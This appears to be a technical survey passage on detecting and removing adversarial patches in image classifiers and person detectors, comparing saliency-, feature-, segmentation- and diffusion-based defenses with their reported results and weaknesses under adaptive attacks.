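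$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The result is a rough heat map, which software enlarges to the size of the picture.

### Pasting the suspect region onto other pictures

A heat map alone is not enough to distinguish a patch from a face. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) therefore also tests whether pasting the highlighted region into other pictures changes the classifier's output. Attackers usually want a patch that works on any picture, whereas a dog's head pasted into the corner of a bicycle photo rarely makes the classifier output "dog".

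SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and thresholds it at 15% of the highest value. This mask may cover an ordinary object as well as the patch, so SentiNet also classifies separate segments of the picture. It picks the two most confident alternative labels and makes further masks by subtracting the areas that support those labels from the first mask. It then pastes each masked region onto about 100 clean pictures and counts how many now receive the suspect picture's label.

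A large region complicates the count because it covers up whatever the clean picture showed. As a control, SentiNet fills the same area with random noise and records the network's average confidence. High confidence means the region leaves enough of the clean picture visible for the network to recognize it. SentiNet then plots the count and the average confidence for regions from clean pictures, fits a curve along the upper edge of those points and adds a margin. It treats a region well beyond the curve as an attack. The method needs no examples of attacks to set this boundary.

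In this example with invented numbers, the boundary, including its margin, allows 110 − 100c relabelled pictures out of 100 when the average confidence with noise is c.

| Region | Pictures relabelled | Confidence with noise | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adversarial patch | 92 | 0.88 | 22 | Attack |
| Dog's head | 4 | 0.86 | 24 | Clean |
| Bus filling most of the frame | 65 | 0.30 | 80 | Clean |
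| Adversarial poster over half the frame | 94 | 0.15 | 95 | Clean (wrong) |

Without the noise control, the detector would flag the bus as an attack. The control also makes the detector miss the poster, because covering half a picture confuses the network whatever the poster shows. Chou and colleagues found this limit when they made patches larger than about 35% of the picture partly transparent. The detector treated these patches as clean, but they still fooled the classifier 90% of the time.

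SentiNet did well within its intended range. It caught 333 of 338 successful attacks using a patch that covers about a quarter of the picture and makes a classifier output "toaster", and it raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean pictures. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it flagged 93.7% of the attacked frames and 9.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on a road-sign detector that other researchers had secretly trained to misread stop signs carrying a yellow flower, catching 85% of attacks and wrongly flagging 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to that network's coarser heat map.

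Jujutsu performs a similar transplant. It averages the saliency maps of several slightly noisy copies of the picture, then replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood, so that an isolated bright pixel cannot divert the search. It draws a box around the highest value and copies the contents into a picture that the attacker has never seen. Chen and colleagues found that pasting at a random position could cause false alarms, because the copied piece might cover the second picture's main object and determine the label, so they paste it where the second picture is least salient. If both pictures then get the same label, Jujutsu reports an attack.

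Jujutsu also repairs the original image, because masking a patch can leave too little to recognize. In one example, masking changed the classifier's answer from "toaster" to "monitor", which was still wrong. The classifier gave the correct label, "drumstick", only after a generative network filled in the masked area. Jujutsu's threat model covers only a single patch in one place.

Both tests check whether the same label appears wherever the patch is pasted, which suits classifiers and appearing attacks. A hiding patch produces no such label, and pasting the patch onto an empty street would change nothing. A defender could instead paste it onto pictures of people and count how many the detector stops detecting. But a plain board of the same size would hide some of them too, so the comparison with noise would matter even more.

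### Removing the saliency

An informed attacker can try to keep the patch from standing out in the heat map. Chou and colleagues tested this by optimizing patches to both fool the classifier and shrink their own Grad-CAM region. The goals conflicted, and at the best balance between them, a patch achieved both on about 10% of pictures. They concluded that lowering a patch's saliency directly weakens the attack.

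That conclusion doesn't extend to hiding attacks. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, computed Grad-CAM maps for patches that hide people from YOLO, using the score for the class "person". The patch's pixels often raised that score the most, although they had expected the patch to lower it. These patches work by lowering objectness instead. For 50.3% of patch pixels, the change that lowered objectness increased the Grad-CAM score, compared with 7.93% of ordinary pixels. Liang and colleagues suggest that the detector may see a phantom person in front of the real one.

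Their first defense colours the 15% of pixels with the highest scores grey and runs the detector again. This recovered 46 of 50 hidden people and lost none of 50 people in clean pictures. The percentage is a compromise, since in their example the detector missed the person when they filtered less than 10% or more than 30% of the pixels. A pattern that fills much more than 15% of the picture would stay partly visible.

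Liang and colleagues then attacked this filter themselves. They adjusted patch pixels to lower the Grad-CAM score, mostly choosing pixels they could change without raising objectness. They also blurred and darkened the patches to imitate printing. After they cut the patches' total scores by about 70%, 28 of the 50 patches evaded the filter.

The difference from SentiNet's 10% is expected given the two kinds of attack. SentiNet measures saliency for the label that the patch must impose, so the attacker can't avoid producing that saliency. Liang and colleagues' filter measures saliency for "person", which a patch that works through objectness doesn't need. A saliency defense is therefore harder to evade when it measures saliency for the output that the attacker must control.

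### Extreme values inside the network

Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which Yu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, acts directly on the network's internal values. At each position in a layer, the values of all the feature maps form a list, or feature vector. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values, measures its overall strength. The clothing study by Zhang and colleagues explains that FNC relies on patches usually producing larger norms than ordinary regions, and that it puts an upper bound on the norm throughout the network. With a bound of τ, such a clip has the form

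$$v\leftarrow v\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

For example, the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Limiting the norm to 2 scales the vector down to (1.2, 1.6), which keeps the ratio between its values. FNC doesn't need to locate the patch, so it cannot mask the wrong object. It also weakens strong responses from ordinary objects, but those objects remain in the image.

Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy (APE), by Kim, Yu and Ro (2022), has two stages, which Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024) call masking and refinement in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*. According to the clothing study, APE locates suspicious areas by looking for outlying features at several depths of the network, then clips the outlying first-layer values inside those areas. Clipping a wrongly flagged area therefore does less damage than blacking out its pixels would, but a patch that the first stage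 misses is not clipped.

Z-Mask, which Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues published in 2023, masks the pixels that correspond to internal activations with z-scores above a threshold. A z-score is how many standard deviations a value is from the average. If an activation averages 2 on clean pictures with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 has a z-score of 8.

All these methods depend on the patch producing abnormal values, but the sum at the start of this section shows why a larger pattern can work without them. FNC was the defense that failed against the enlarged adaptive patch in the clothing study. That patch's edges were 1.5 times as long, giving it 2.25 times the area, so each position needed less than half the excess to produce the same total. The larger area may also have helped in other ways, such as by covering more of the person.

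### Comparing part of the picture with the whole

After breaking their own filter, Liang and colleagues looked for a cue that doesn't depend on how the patch works. If a detector finds a person in part of a clean picture, it should still find that person in a larger part that includes the first. A patch breaks this pattern, because the detector may find the person from the legs alone but miss the person once the view includes the patch.

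Their method divides the picture into 361 blocks and starts from the block most likely to show a person. It then enlarges the region step by step and runs the detector each time. The region grows towards the blocks most likely to show a person until the detector finds someone, and then towards the blocks with the highest entropy, where Jedi also looks for patches. If a detected person disappears, the method raises an alarm and returns the person from the previous region.

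The check caught 48 of 50 ordinary patches, 47 of 50 that Liang and colleagues had adjusted to evade the Grad-CAM filter, and all 20 photographs of an adversarial T-shirt. It can also expose a changed label, as when the detector labels a part "person" and the whole "dog". None of 100 clean pictures caused a false alarm, but with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

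The title promises that the method will always catch an attacker, and Liang and colleagues call the detection rule robust, but they never built an attack against it. The patches adjusted to evade the Grad-CAM filter tested only that filter, and the detection rule doesn't use Grad-CAM. To support the claim of robustness, they argue that attackers won't use a patch large enough to cover the face or most of the body, because it would look odd and be of little use.

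Part of the argument is sound. The growing region eventually covers the whole picture, where the patch hides the person. If the detector found the person at any earlier step, it must lose them at a later one, which raises the alarm. The attacker therefore gains nothing by steering the region's growth after a detection, and can avoid the alarm only if the patch hides the person at every step.

An attacker could try to evade this method by wearing a pattern over the whole body, which would put adversarial pixels into nearly every region that shows the person. If the detector never finds anyone, the method gets the same sequence of results as it would for an empty street. Such a pattern need not look odd on clothing, which removes the main reason to expect attackers to avoid it.

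An attacker could try to use a smaller patch to control where the search starts. The method starts at the block with the highest probability for "person", and Liang and colleagues found that these patches often raise the "person" score while lowering objectness. An attacker could strengthen that effect so that the search begins on the patch, and every later region would then include it. The method's successes against ordinary patches show that this doesn't usually happen by accident, but they are little evidence about a patch optimized to do it. The evidence indicates that the check makes small patches harder to use, but it falls well short of showing that informed attacks are nearly impossible.

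### Canaries and woodpeckers

*Fight Fire with Fire*, by Liang, Li, Huang and colleagues, adds the defender's own patterns to the picture. It uses the weak detections that a hiding patch typically leaves, which score above zero but below the detector's threshold. The defense collects the discarded boxes that score above about 0.05 and treats each as a place where someone may be hidden. If there are none, it accepts the picture as clean.

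At or beside each box, the defense pastes a "canary", a small picture of something like a zebra that the detector can only just recognize. The researchers optimize the canary's pixels to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{canary}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{benign}-\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

Both terms measure how badly the detector recognizes the canary, the first in clean pictures and the second in attacked ones. Minimizing the expression therefore favours a canary that the detector recognizes in clean pictures but misses near an adversarial patch. A λ of 2 gives priority to the clean pictures. If the detector misses the canary, the defense raises an alarm.

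A "woodpecker", by contrast, starts as random noise and is optimized to make the detector find the hidden person again. If a new person appears, the defense raises an alarm. Plain black, grey or noisy squares did not make the detector find the person. The woodpecker also worked without touching the adversarial patch, so its effect doesn't come from covering the patch.

Together the two patterns reached an F1 score of 0.964 across four attacks and five detectors, with false alarms on 5.5% of clean pictures. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Canaries work best for the class they were made for. On attacked pictures of bicycles, a canary trained on people scored 0.786, while a bicycle canary scored 0.920. A canary made for cars scored 0.954 on a set with 100 attacked street scenes.

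The researchers also attacked their own defense, optimizing a separate patch for each of 488 pictures.

| Defense | Pictures in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| One canary in a fixed position | 338 |
| One of three canaries, in one of two positions at random | 0 |
| One woodpecker in a fixed position | 228 |
| One woodpecker in one of two positions at random | 0 |

A fixed pattern is clearly unsafe. The Universal Defensive Frame, an earlier defense that adds the same trained frame to every picture, failed on 357 of the 488. The zeros are impressive, particularly since it is easier to make a patch for a single picture than one that works everywhere. The attempts against randomly chosen canaries took more than 37 days of computing.

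The paper concludes that such attacks become "exceedingly challenging, if not impossible", but it defines complete evasion as defeating every possible arrangement. If the zeros follow that definition, they don't show how often a patch gets past one randomly chosen arrangement. Three canaries and two positions give six arrangements, so a patch that defeats four of them would pass a single check two times out of three. If the defense chooses again for every frame of a video, the same patch would get through ten frames in a row less than 2% of the time.

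An attacker can also try to remove the weak boxes, so that the defense has nowhere to put a canary. In a test on 40 pictures, the researchers enlarged the patch until the person's score fell below 0.05. On average, the patch grew from about 22% of the target's area to 105%. They consider a patch that large too conspicuous to be practical, which is fair for a board that someone carries. But an adversarial texture on clothing or a vehicle already covers most of the visible surface, so needing more area is little obstacle to its designer.

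### Access and running time

Unlike defenses based on image statistics, most of these methods need some access to the detector's workings.

| Defense | Access while running | Extra work per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Digital watermarking | Gradients | A saliency map |
| SentiNet | Gradients and feature maps | 200 test pictures per region, about 2.5 seconds in all |
| Jujutsu | Gradients | Several saliency maps, a transplant and a repair |
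| FNC | Internal features, which it changes | Clipping during the normal run |
| APE | Internal features, which it changes | A search for outliers, then clipping |
| Z-Mask | Internal activations | A mask and a second run |
| Grad-CAM filter | Gradients and feature maps | About 0.085 seconds for filtering, and a second run |
| Part-and-whole check | Boxes and class probabilities | A run for each step, about 1.5 seconds in all |
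| Canary and woodpecker | Boxes with low scores | Up to two further runs, about 0.1 seconds in all |

The times come from different computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Canaries and woodpeckers also need gradients, but only while researchers optimize them. An operator can then use them with an unmodified detector, provided it outputs its low-confidence boxes.

Liang and colleagues suggest running their slow check on a sample of video frames. This could suit a guarded entrance, where a person stays in view for several seconds. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that SentiNet's delay could make it impractical for autonomous driving.

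## Networks trained to detect or segment patches

Some defenders look for patches using properties chosen in advance, such as gradients, entropy and saliency. Others train a neural network on thousands of attacked images with the patch locations labelled. The network learns which combinations of colour, texture and shape suggest a patch. It can catch patches that no simple statistic would flag, but it may miss patches unlike those in its training set.

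### Segment and Complete

Segment and Complete (SAC) places a separate network in front of an unmodified detector. The network is a U-Net, which compresses an image into coarse features, expands them back to full size and outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. To train it, Liu and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN detector and made 55,000 images with 100×100-pixel patches. They had pasted in the patches themselves, so they knew which pixels to label as patch. If the network gives a patch pixel a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

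In a second stage, called self adversarial training, Liu and colleagues attacked the segmenter itself. An optimizer searches for the patch content P that makes the penalty as large as possible, and the segmenter then trains on the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(S_\theta(x),0)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{P}\,\mathcal{L}(S_\theta(A(x,P)),M)\big]$$

Here S is the segmenter with weights θ, A pastes the patch into the image x, and M is the true position of the patch. The first term penalizes false alarms on clean images, and the second penalizes missed patches. With λ at 0.3, attacked images count a little more than twice as much as clean ones. The detector doesn't appear in the formula, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors. But the patches in this stage only have to evade the segmenter and don't need to fool a detector, so the network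 learns to flag anything that looks like a pasted square.

The segmenter's raw mask may have gaps and stray pixels. SAC completes it by assuming that the patch is a square of a known size. For every possible position of the square, it counts the pixels where the square and the raw mask disagree (the Hamming distance) and divides by the square's area. It then masks every square for which this ratio is at most γ. Suppose a patch measures 10 by 10 pixels, and the segmenter finds 88 of its pixels but also marks 5 outside it. The true square and the raw mask disagree on 17 pixels, 12 missed and 5 extra, so the ratio is 0.17. If γ is 0.2, SAC masks all 100 pixels of the patch, plus any neighbouring squares that also meet the threshold.

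The completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch only if the raw mask is within γ of the truth, and nothing guarantees that it will be. The guarantee is weaker when the patch size is unknown, because Liu and colleagues then try several sizes, starting with a low γ and raising it until some square passes. If the segmenter finds only one 50-pixel corner of a 100-pixel patch, that corner matches a 50-pixel square perfectly but differs from the true square by a ratio of 0.75. The search therefore stops at the smaller square and leaves about three-quarters of the patch visible.

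On COCO, a 100-pixel patch at a random position lowered mean average precision from 49.0 to 14.4, and SAC raised it to 45.0. The score with SAC was still 44.0 when the attack took the segmenter into account, although Zheng and colleagues later defeated SAC easily with an adaptive attack. An adversarially trained detector scored only 18.6 under attack, and its score on clean images fell to 40.2, whereas SAC left the clean-image score unchanged. On xView, a collection of overhead images, SAC raised the score under adaptive attack from 5.3 to 22.1, compared with 27.2 without a patch.

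Liu and colleagues optimized a new patch for every image and position, which is a stronger attack than using one pattern for all images. But the test patches were squares made by the same kind of optimization as the training patches, with no term that rewarded smoothness or printable colours. For a physical test, they outlined each printed patch in the APRICOT photographs pixel by pixel to create APRICOT-Mask. Without a defense, the attack success rate was only 7.97%, and a segmenter trained on those outlines reduced it to 2.17%.

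### Masking without being told where the patch is

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also trains a network to mark patches pixel by pixel and places it in front of an unmodified model. The marked pixels are repainted with the mean pixel value, which many networks convert to zero before processing an image. Two-stage adversarial training prepares the network for adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues applied the method to image classification, object detection and video classification. It assumes that patches are "highly textured", which smooth or natural-looking patches may not be.

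A defender can also train a masking network without showing it the correct masks. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, put a U-Net called MaskNet in front of a detector f and train it to minimize the detector's errors:

$$\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{p}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'\odot g(x';\xi)),y)\big]$$

MaskNet (g, with weights ξ) gives each pixel of the attacked image x′ a value from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep). The attacker chooses the patch p with full access to both MaskNet and the detector, and training then updates only MaskNet's weights. Covering the patch restores the correct boxes and lowers the loss, while covering a person usually raises it. MaskNet therefore learns to improve detection directly, while SAC's segmenter learns to match the outline of the patch. The disadvantage is that MaskNet's masks depend on the detector used in training.

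On COCO, an attack lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision from 52.3 to 26.1. MaskNet raised it to 46.8, with only a 0.3-point loss on clean images. For Inria's pedestrian photographs, Chiang and colleagues also trained the detector's weights. The detector then scored 88.3 under an attack with 100 optimization steps, compared with 0 without a defense. Adversarial training alone scored 90.1 under a 10-step attack but 48.6 under a 100-step attack.

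The adversarially trained detector also scored higher when people wore squares of random noise (95.4) than on clean images (88.9). Every training patch sat on a person, so the detector probably learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person. Chiang and colleagues argue that MaskNet prevents this shortcut because a masked patch contains only zeros. But their system still scored 92.2 with noise squares and 87.8 without, so some of the shortcut seems to have remained. Masking leaves a black square in the middle of the body, which could serve as the same cue.

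MaskNet also lost accuracy when the patches changed position, size or shape. The Inria training patches were squares at the middle of the body, 80% as wide as the person. Lower, smaller, larger or elongated patches reduced the score from 88.6 to between 81.0 and 82.5, even though the optimization method was the same. In other failures, the mask left part of a patch visible, covered people nearby or caused the detector to report a person who wasn't there.

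### Treating the patch as an object to detect

Ad-YOLO uses the object detector itself to detect patches, without a separate network. For the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, YOLOv2 outputs 25 numbers per candidate box. Ji and colleagues changed only the last layer, adding a 26th number for a "patch" class.

To obtain varied training patches, Ji and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, retrained it on images containing the resulting patches, and attacked the retrained version. Three such rounds left them with four models. They ran five attacks on each model and took ten snapshots per attack, which gave a set of 200 patches called Inria-Patch. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of these patches and kept 40 for testing.

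Ad-YOLO's average precision for people was 79.70 on the training images and 77.82 when both the people and the patches were new. That small drop is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar attacks, because all 200 patches came from the same attack method and the same four models. Ad-YOLO also scored 80.31 against a patch optimized specifically to defeat it, while YOLOv2 scored 33.93 against a patch optimized to defeat YOLOv2.

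Ad-YOLO's training images have labels for both the person and the patch, so its training is partly adversarial training. It can find a person without finding the patch, as it did in some crowded scenes with overlapping patches. But when Zheng and colleagues tested an appearing attack aimed at the class "person", Ad-YOLO sometimes labeled the patch itself as a person. Using Ad-YOLO slightly increased the score for these false detections of people on five of six detectors.

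Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *NAPGuard*, make "patch" the only class. Their defense, published in 2024, is a modified YOLOv5 for finding naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures. They argue that such patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. During training, the network therefore processes each image x together with a sharpened copy:

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$$

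The term ∇²x, the Laplacian, compares each pixel with its neighbours. In the common version with four neighbours, it adds up their values and subtracts four times the pixel's own. For a pixel of 0.6 surrounded by pixels of 0.5, that gives 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the sharpened value is 1.0. A difference of 0.1 has become 0.5, while flat areas stay as they were. Sharpening strengthens fine detail across the image, so the patch stands out less. The training loss is

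$$(1-\alpha)L_d+\alpha L_a+\beta L_p$$

L<sub>d</sub> and L<sub>a</sub> are the detection errors on the original and the sharpened copy. L<sub>p</sub> is the squared difference between the network's internal features for the two versions, so minimizing it favours features that don't depend on unusual detail in the patch. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 10.

When the trained network is in use, a second component is meant to suppress misleading natural features. It removes fine detail from a copy of the image, selects the pixels whose value in that copy is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and blurs them in the original. By that formula, the selected pixels are the brightest areas, and there is no obvious reason for misleading features to lie there.

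Wu and colleagues tested both components on GAP, their own collection of 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic. A plain YOLOv5 trained on GAP located patches with an average precision of 76.84. Nearly all of the improvement over this came from the training method, feature alignment, which raised the precision to 91.89 on its own. Blurring alone raised it to 77.19, and the two together raised it to 92.24.

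On the same test, SAC scored 20.31 and PatchZero 10.70. *PatchZero* reports that its defense transfers to other shapes and attack types, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim, but these scores are evidence against it. However, the comparison is uneven because SAC and PatchZero kept their original training data, while the plain YOLOv5 had trained on GAP. Wu and colleagues also converted the masks to boxes for scoring, which can penalize fragmented but useful masks.

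### Retraining on more kinds of patch

A defense that fails on a new attack may have a poor design, or its training data may have lacked similar patches. For the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) study, Zheng and colleagues separated these explanations by retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard without changing their designs. They built a new dataset for this because the existing ones were small.

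| Dataset | Patches | Images | Source of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 60 | 1,011 | Photographs of printed patches |
| GAP | 25 | 9,266 | Patches pasted into Inria and COCO photographs |
| APDE | 94 | 94,000 | Patches pasted into Inria and COCO photographs |

Of the 94 patches, 88 come from only eight attack methods, each aimed at 11 detectors, and several of those methods are variants of one another. For the retraining, Zheng and colleagues left out all patches from three methods, AdvCloak, AdvTshirt and an appearing attack, so the networks trained on 90 types. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt both optimize a patch to withstand the stretching and folding of cloth. The scores below are average precision for finding people, before and after retraining.

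| Attack | NAPGuard | Ad-YOLO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 83.61 → 86.31 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 51.82 → 71.61 |
| AdvTexture | 68.51 → 85.30 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 58.16 → 71.36 |
| AdvPatch | 78.45 → 85.10 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 56.53 → 73.29 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 78.96 → 85.42 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 70.03 → 76.86 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.37 → 85.71 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 68.50 → 76.48 |
| AdvCloak (not in training) | 52.21 → 73.16 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 4.17 → 71.29 |
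| AdvTshirt (not in training) | 50.21 → 70.89 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 34.27 → 64.47 |

All 21 scores rose, by an average of 15.09 points. Without SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak, the average gain is about 12.5 points. The median of all 21 gains is about 8.

The last two rows are the best evidence that training on varied patches helps, because they test attacks that were not in the training data. In the first five rows, the test images apparently contain the same patches as the training images, since Zheng and colleagues seem to have divided the dataset by image and not by patch. Gains against the two unseen attacks were larger, averaging nearly 29 points, partly because the defenses started from such low scores. SAC's result against AdvCloak indicates that its failure against that attack came mostly from its training data. However, both unseen attacks were designed to hide people from YOLOv2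 or YOLOv3, and the training set contained many other patches made against those detectors.

Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points against AdvCloak. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why, but Wu and colleagues ran an experiment that suggests a reason. They trained YOLOv5 on GAP twice, once with "patch" as the only class and once with the ordinary object classes as well, as in Ad-YOLO. Average precision for locating AdvCloak patches was 59.94 with the single class and 10.29 with all the classes. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to learning many categories at once. The APDE test also removed one of Ad-YOLO's advantages, because it used Ad-YOLO only to produce masks for other detectors, which had not been trained on people wearing patches.

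The kind of patch in the training set matters as well as the number. SAC reached 63.19 against AdvCloak after training on GAP with the test attacks removed, so even that small collection produced most of the gain. Against AdvTshirt, SAC reached 45.06 with GAP and 64.47 with APDE. Training on APRICOT instead lowered NAPGuard's score from 52.21 to 43.85 against AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 against AdvTshirt. APRICOT's patches are appearing attacks, so training on them may not prepare a detector well for patches that hide people.

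### Learning from a single patch

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the most extreme form of this dependence by training on one patch and testing on nine others. Their system passes features from an existing image network to a simple classifier. It decides only whether an image contains a patch, so it could raise an alarm but cannot produce a mask. The dataset contains 4,000 clean images and 40,000 attacked ones, made with ten patches.

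When tested on the same patch used in training, the best combination of network and classifier was about 99% accurate. It paired VGG16, an older convolutional network, with AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple rules. On new patches, the best combination was a Vision Transformer, which compares all parts of the image with one another, and a linear classifier. It was 79.9% accurate on COCO images and 76.9% on ImageNet. A defender who selects a system by its accuracy on familiar patches may therefore pick one that generalizes poorly. Average accuracy on COCO also ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch.

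Kumar and Agarwal then added three kinds of random noise, like those a noisy camera sensor might produce, to the test images. Accuracy on unseen patches fell by about 6 points. They also report that noise makes patches more harmful to object detectors. YOLOv8's mean average precision fell from 36.69 to 33.41 with a patch, and to 15.87 with a patch and noise. Those figures don't include noise without a patch, so the second drop may come mostly from the noise.

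### Hardening detectors and patches in turn

A defender can enlarge the training set by attacking each new version of the detector and training on the result, as Ji and colleagues did for three rounds. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) used more rounds in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. A first-order patch attacks an ordinary YOLOv10 detector. Training on that patch produces a first-order detector, which a second-order patch then attacks, and so on up to fifth-order detectors and sixth-order patches.

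This contest had four versions. Each round added either one new patch or three, and the detector trained on either only the newest patches or all patches so far. During training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. A much higher chance could teach the detector that a patch is part of a person, a shortcut that also appeared in the MaskNet experiments.

Bayer and colleagues tested every detector on every order of patch, using four patches per order that were not used in training. Their average precision covers several IoU thresholds up to 0.95, so it is lower than scores that require an IoU of only 0.5. The ordinary detector scored 59 on clean images and 52 when people wore plain grey squares. The grey squares are a control, and the researchers count only losses below the grey-square score.

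Detectors trained on one new patch per round, without any older ones, remained vulnerable, losing a further 10 points on average and up to 16. Training on three new patches per round worked better, but the detectors partly lost their resistance to the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this. Even then, the newest patches did more damage than grey squares, and the paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough.

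Bayer and colleagues also tried the patches from this contest on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors that had not taken part. In the versions that kept all earlier patches, later patches tended to do more damage to these detectors, though unevenly. In the versions that trained only on the newest patches, the second-order patches were markedly stronger than the first, but later ones grew weaker. An attacker can therefore use a hardened detector to develop patches that work on unprotected ones.

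The detectors were trained on patches 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of the person's box, but the main test used patches 50% as wide, so this mismatch may explain some of the remaining vulnerability. Optimizing one patch took about 3.5 hours on a desktop graphics card, and six orders were too few to tell whether the contest eventually settles. Bayer and colleagues hardened only the detector, so their results don't show whether a segmenter like SAC's would improve, or forget, in the same way.

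## Generative models that reconstruct the image

A network trained to find patches depends on the patches in its training set. A defender can avoid this by training a network on ordinary photographs alone and treating any part of an image it cannot reproduce as suspect. The network can be an autoencoder or a diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures step by step, so it can produce a new picture from pure noise or fill a gap in an existing one.

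The approach assumes that patches are out of distribution, meaning unlike the network's training images. But a network that reconstructs images very well may also reconstruct the patch, leaving no difference to detect. A network can also reconstruct a harmless but unusual object badly, causing the defense to remove it.

### Rebuilding the image in blocks

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, divide the image into small blocks and pass each one through an autoencoder trained on clean images. Their defense, NutNet, uses the reconstruction error as its suspicion score. In its usual form, this is the average squared difference between the n values x<sub>i</sub> of a block and the rebuilt values x̂<sub>i</sub>:

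$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold for the mean squared error is 0.01. If each rebuilt value in a block of pavement is off by 0.03, the error is 0.0009 and NutNet leaves the block unchanged. If each value in a patch block is off by 0.2, the error is 0.04 and NutNet covers the block with mid-grey.

NutNet's autoencoder must rebuild clean blocks well and everything else badly. Ordinary training rewards only accurate rebuilding of clean blocks, so Lin and colleagues added a procedure they call destructive training, which aims to stop the network from rebuilding anything but clean images. They report that NutNet increases running time by only 8%. It was the most effective defense in the APDE comparison, although Zheng and colleagues rated it only average at locating patches. It also tended to mistake background for patches.

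### Finding and repainting with one diffusion model

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Defense Against Patch Attacks Based on Diffusion Model*, present *DIFFender*, a defense that uses a single diffusion model to find the patch and paint over it. DIFFender adds noise to the picture, has the model remove it, and compares the denoised versions. The model handles an adversarial region less consistently than its surroundings, so large differences between the versions indicate the patch. DIFFender gives the model one text prompt for locating the patch and another for restoring the picture.

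DIFFender was tested mainly on image classification and face recognition. If repainting shifts a dog slightly, a classifier may still recognize it, but a detector also has to put its box in the right place. Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of DIFFender for their own tests because the published code was incomplete, so its weak results in those tests may not fully reflect the original.

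*DiffPAD* instead shrinks the image, restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, and uses a threshold to locate the patch. *Diffbias* (2026) also uses one model to both locate and repaint the patch, and reports no loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Regenerating everything, then choosing what to keep

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, reverse the usual order by repainting the whole picture before looking for the patch. A diffusion model needs some of the picture as context when it fills a gap, so DisPatch repaints half at a time:

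1. Resize the image I to 512 × 512 pixels and divide it into 32 × 32 cells, coloured like a chessboard. One mask, m<sub>0</sub>, selects the white cells and the other, m<sub>1</sub>, the black ones.
2. Have the diffusion model 𝒟 repaint the white cells using the black ones as context, and the reverse. Join the repainted halves into a new image:

$$\tilde I=\mathcal D(I;m_0)\odot m_0+\mathcal D(I;m_1)\odot m_1$$

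3. At each pixel, measure the distance between the old colour and the new one, then smooth the resulting map.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups with k-means clustering, which places each value with the nearer of two group averages. The group with the larger average becomes the mask A.
5. Use the new image inside the mask and the original elsewhere:

$$\hat I=A\odot\tilde I+(1-A)\odot I$$

DisPatch uses k-means instead of the fixed threshold of other defenses. If five pixels changed by 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45, k-means puts the last two in a separate group. It also splits the pixels of a clean image into two groups, so if the changes are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.07, DisPatch repaints the last two pixels although nothing is wrong. Ma and colleagues accept such errors because the replacement should look much like the original.

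When the model repaints half of a patch that spans several chessboard cells, the other half is part of the context, a difficulty that the paper doesn't discuss. Each cell is 16 pixels wide. For a person 200 pixels tall and 80 wide, the test patches would be about 43 pixels high, or nearly three cells. Ma and colleagues note that patch-like patterns sometimes remain visible in the output, but say the patterns no longer work. If a pattern covered a whole coat, nearly all the nearby context would be adversarial, and the model might continue the pattern closely enough for it to escape the mask.

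### How DisPatch performed

Ma and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, using 288 Inria photographs. NatPatch is a naturalistic patch. The scores below are average precision, averaged over the three detectors.

| Attack | No defense | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| AdvPatch | 55.5 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 92.2 |
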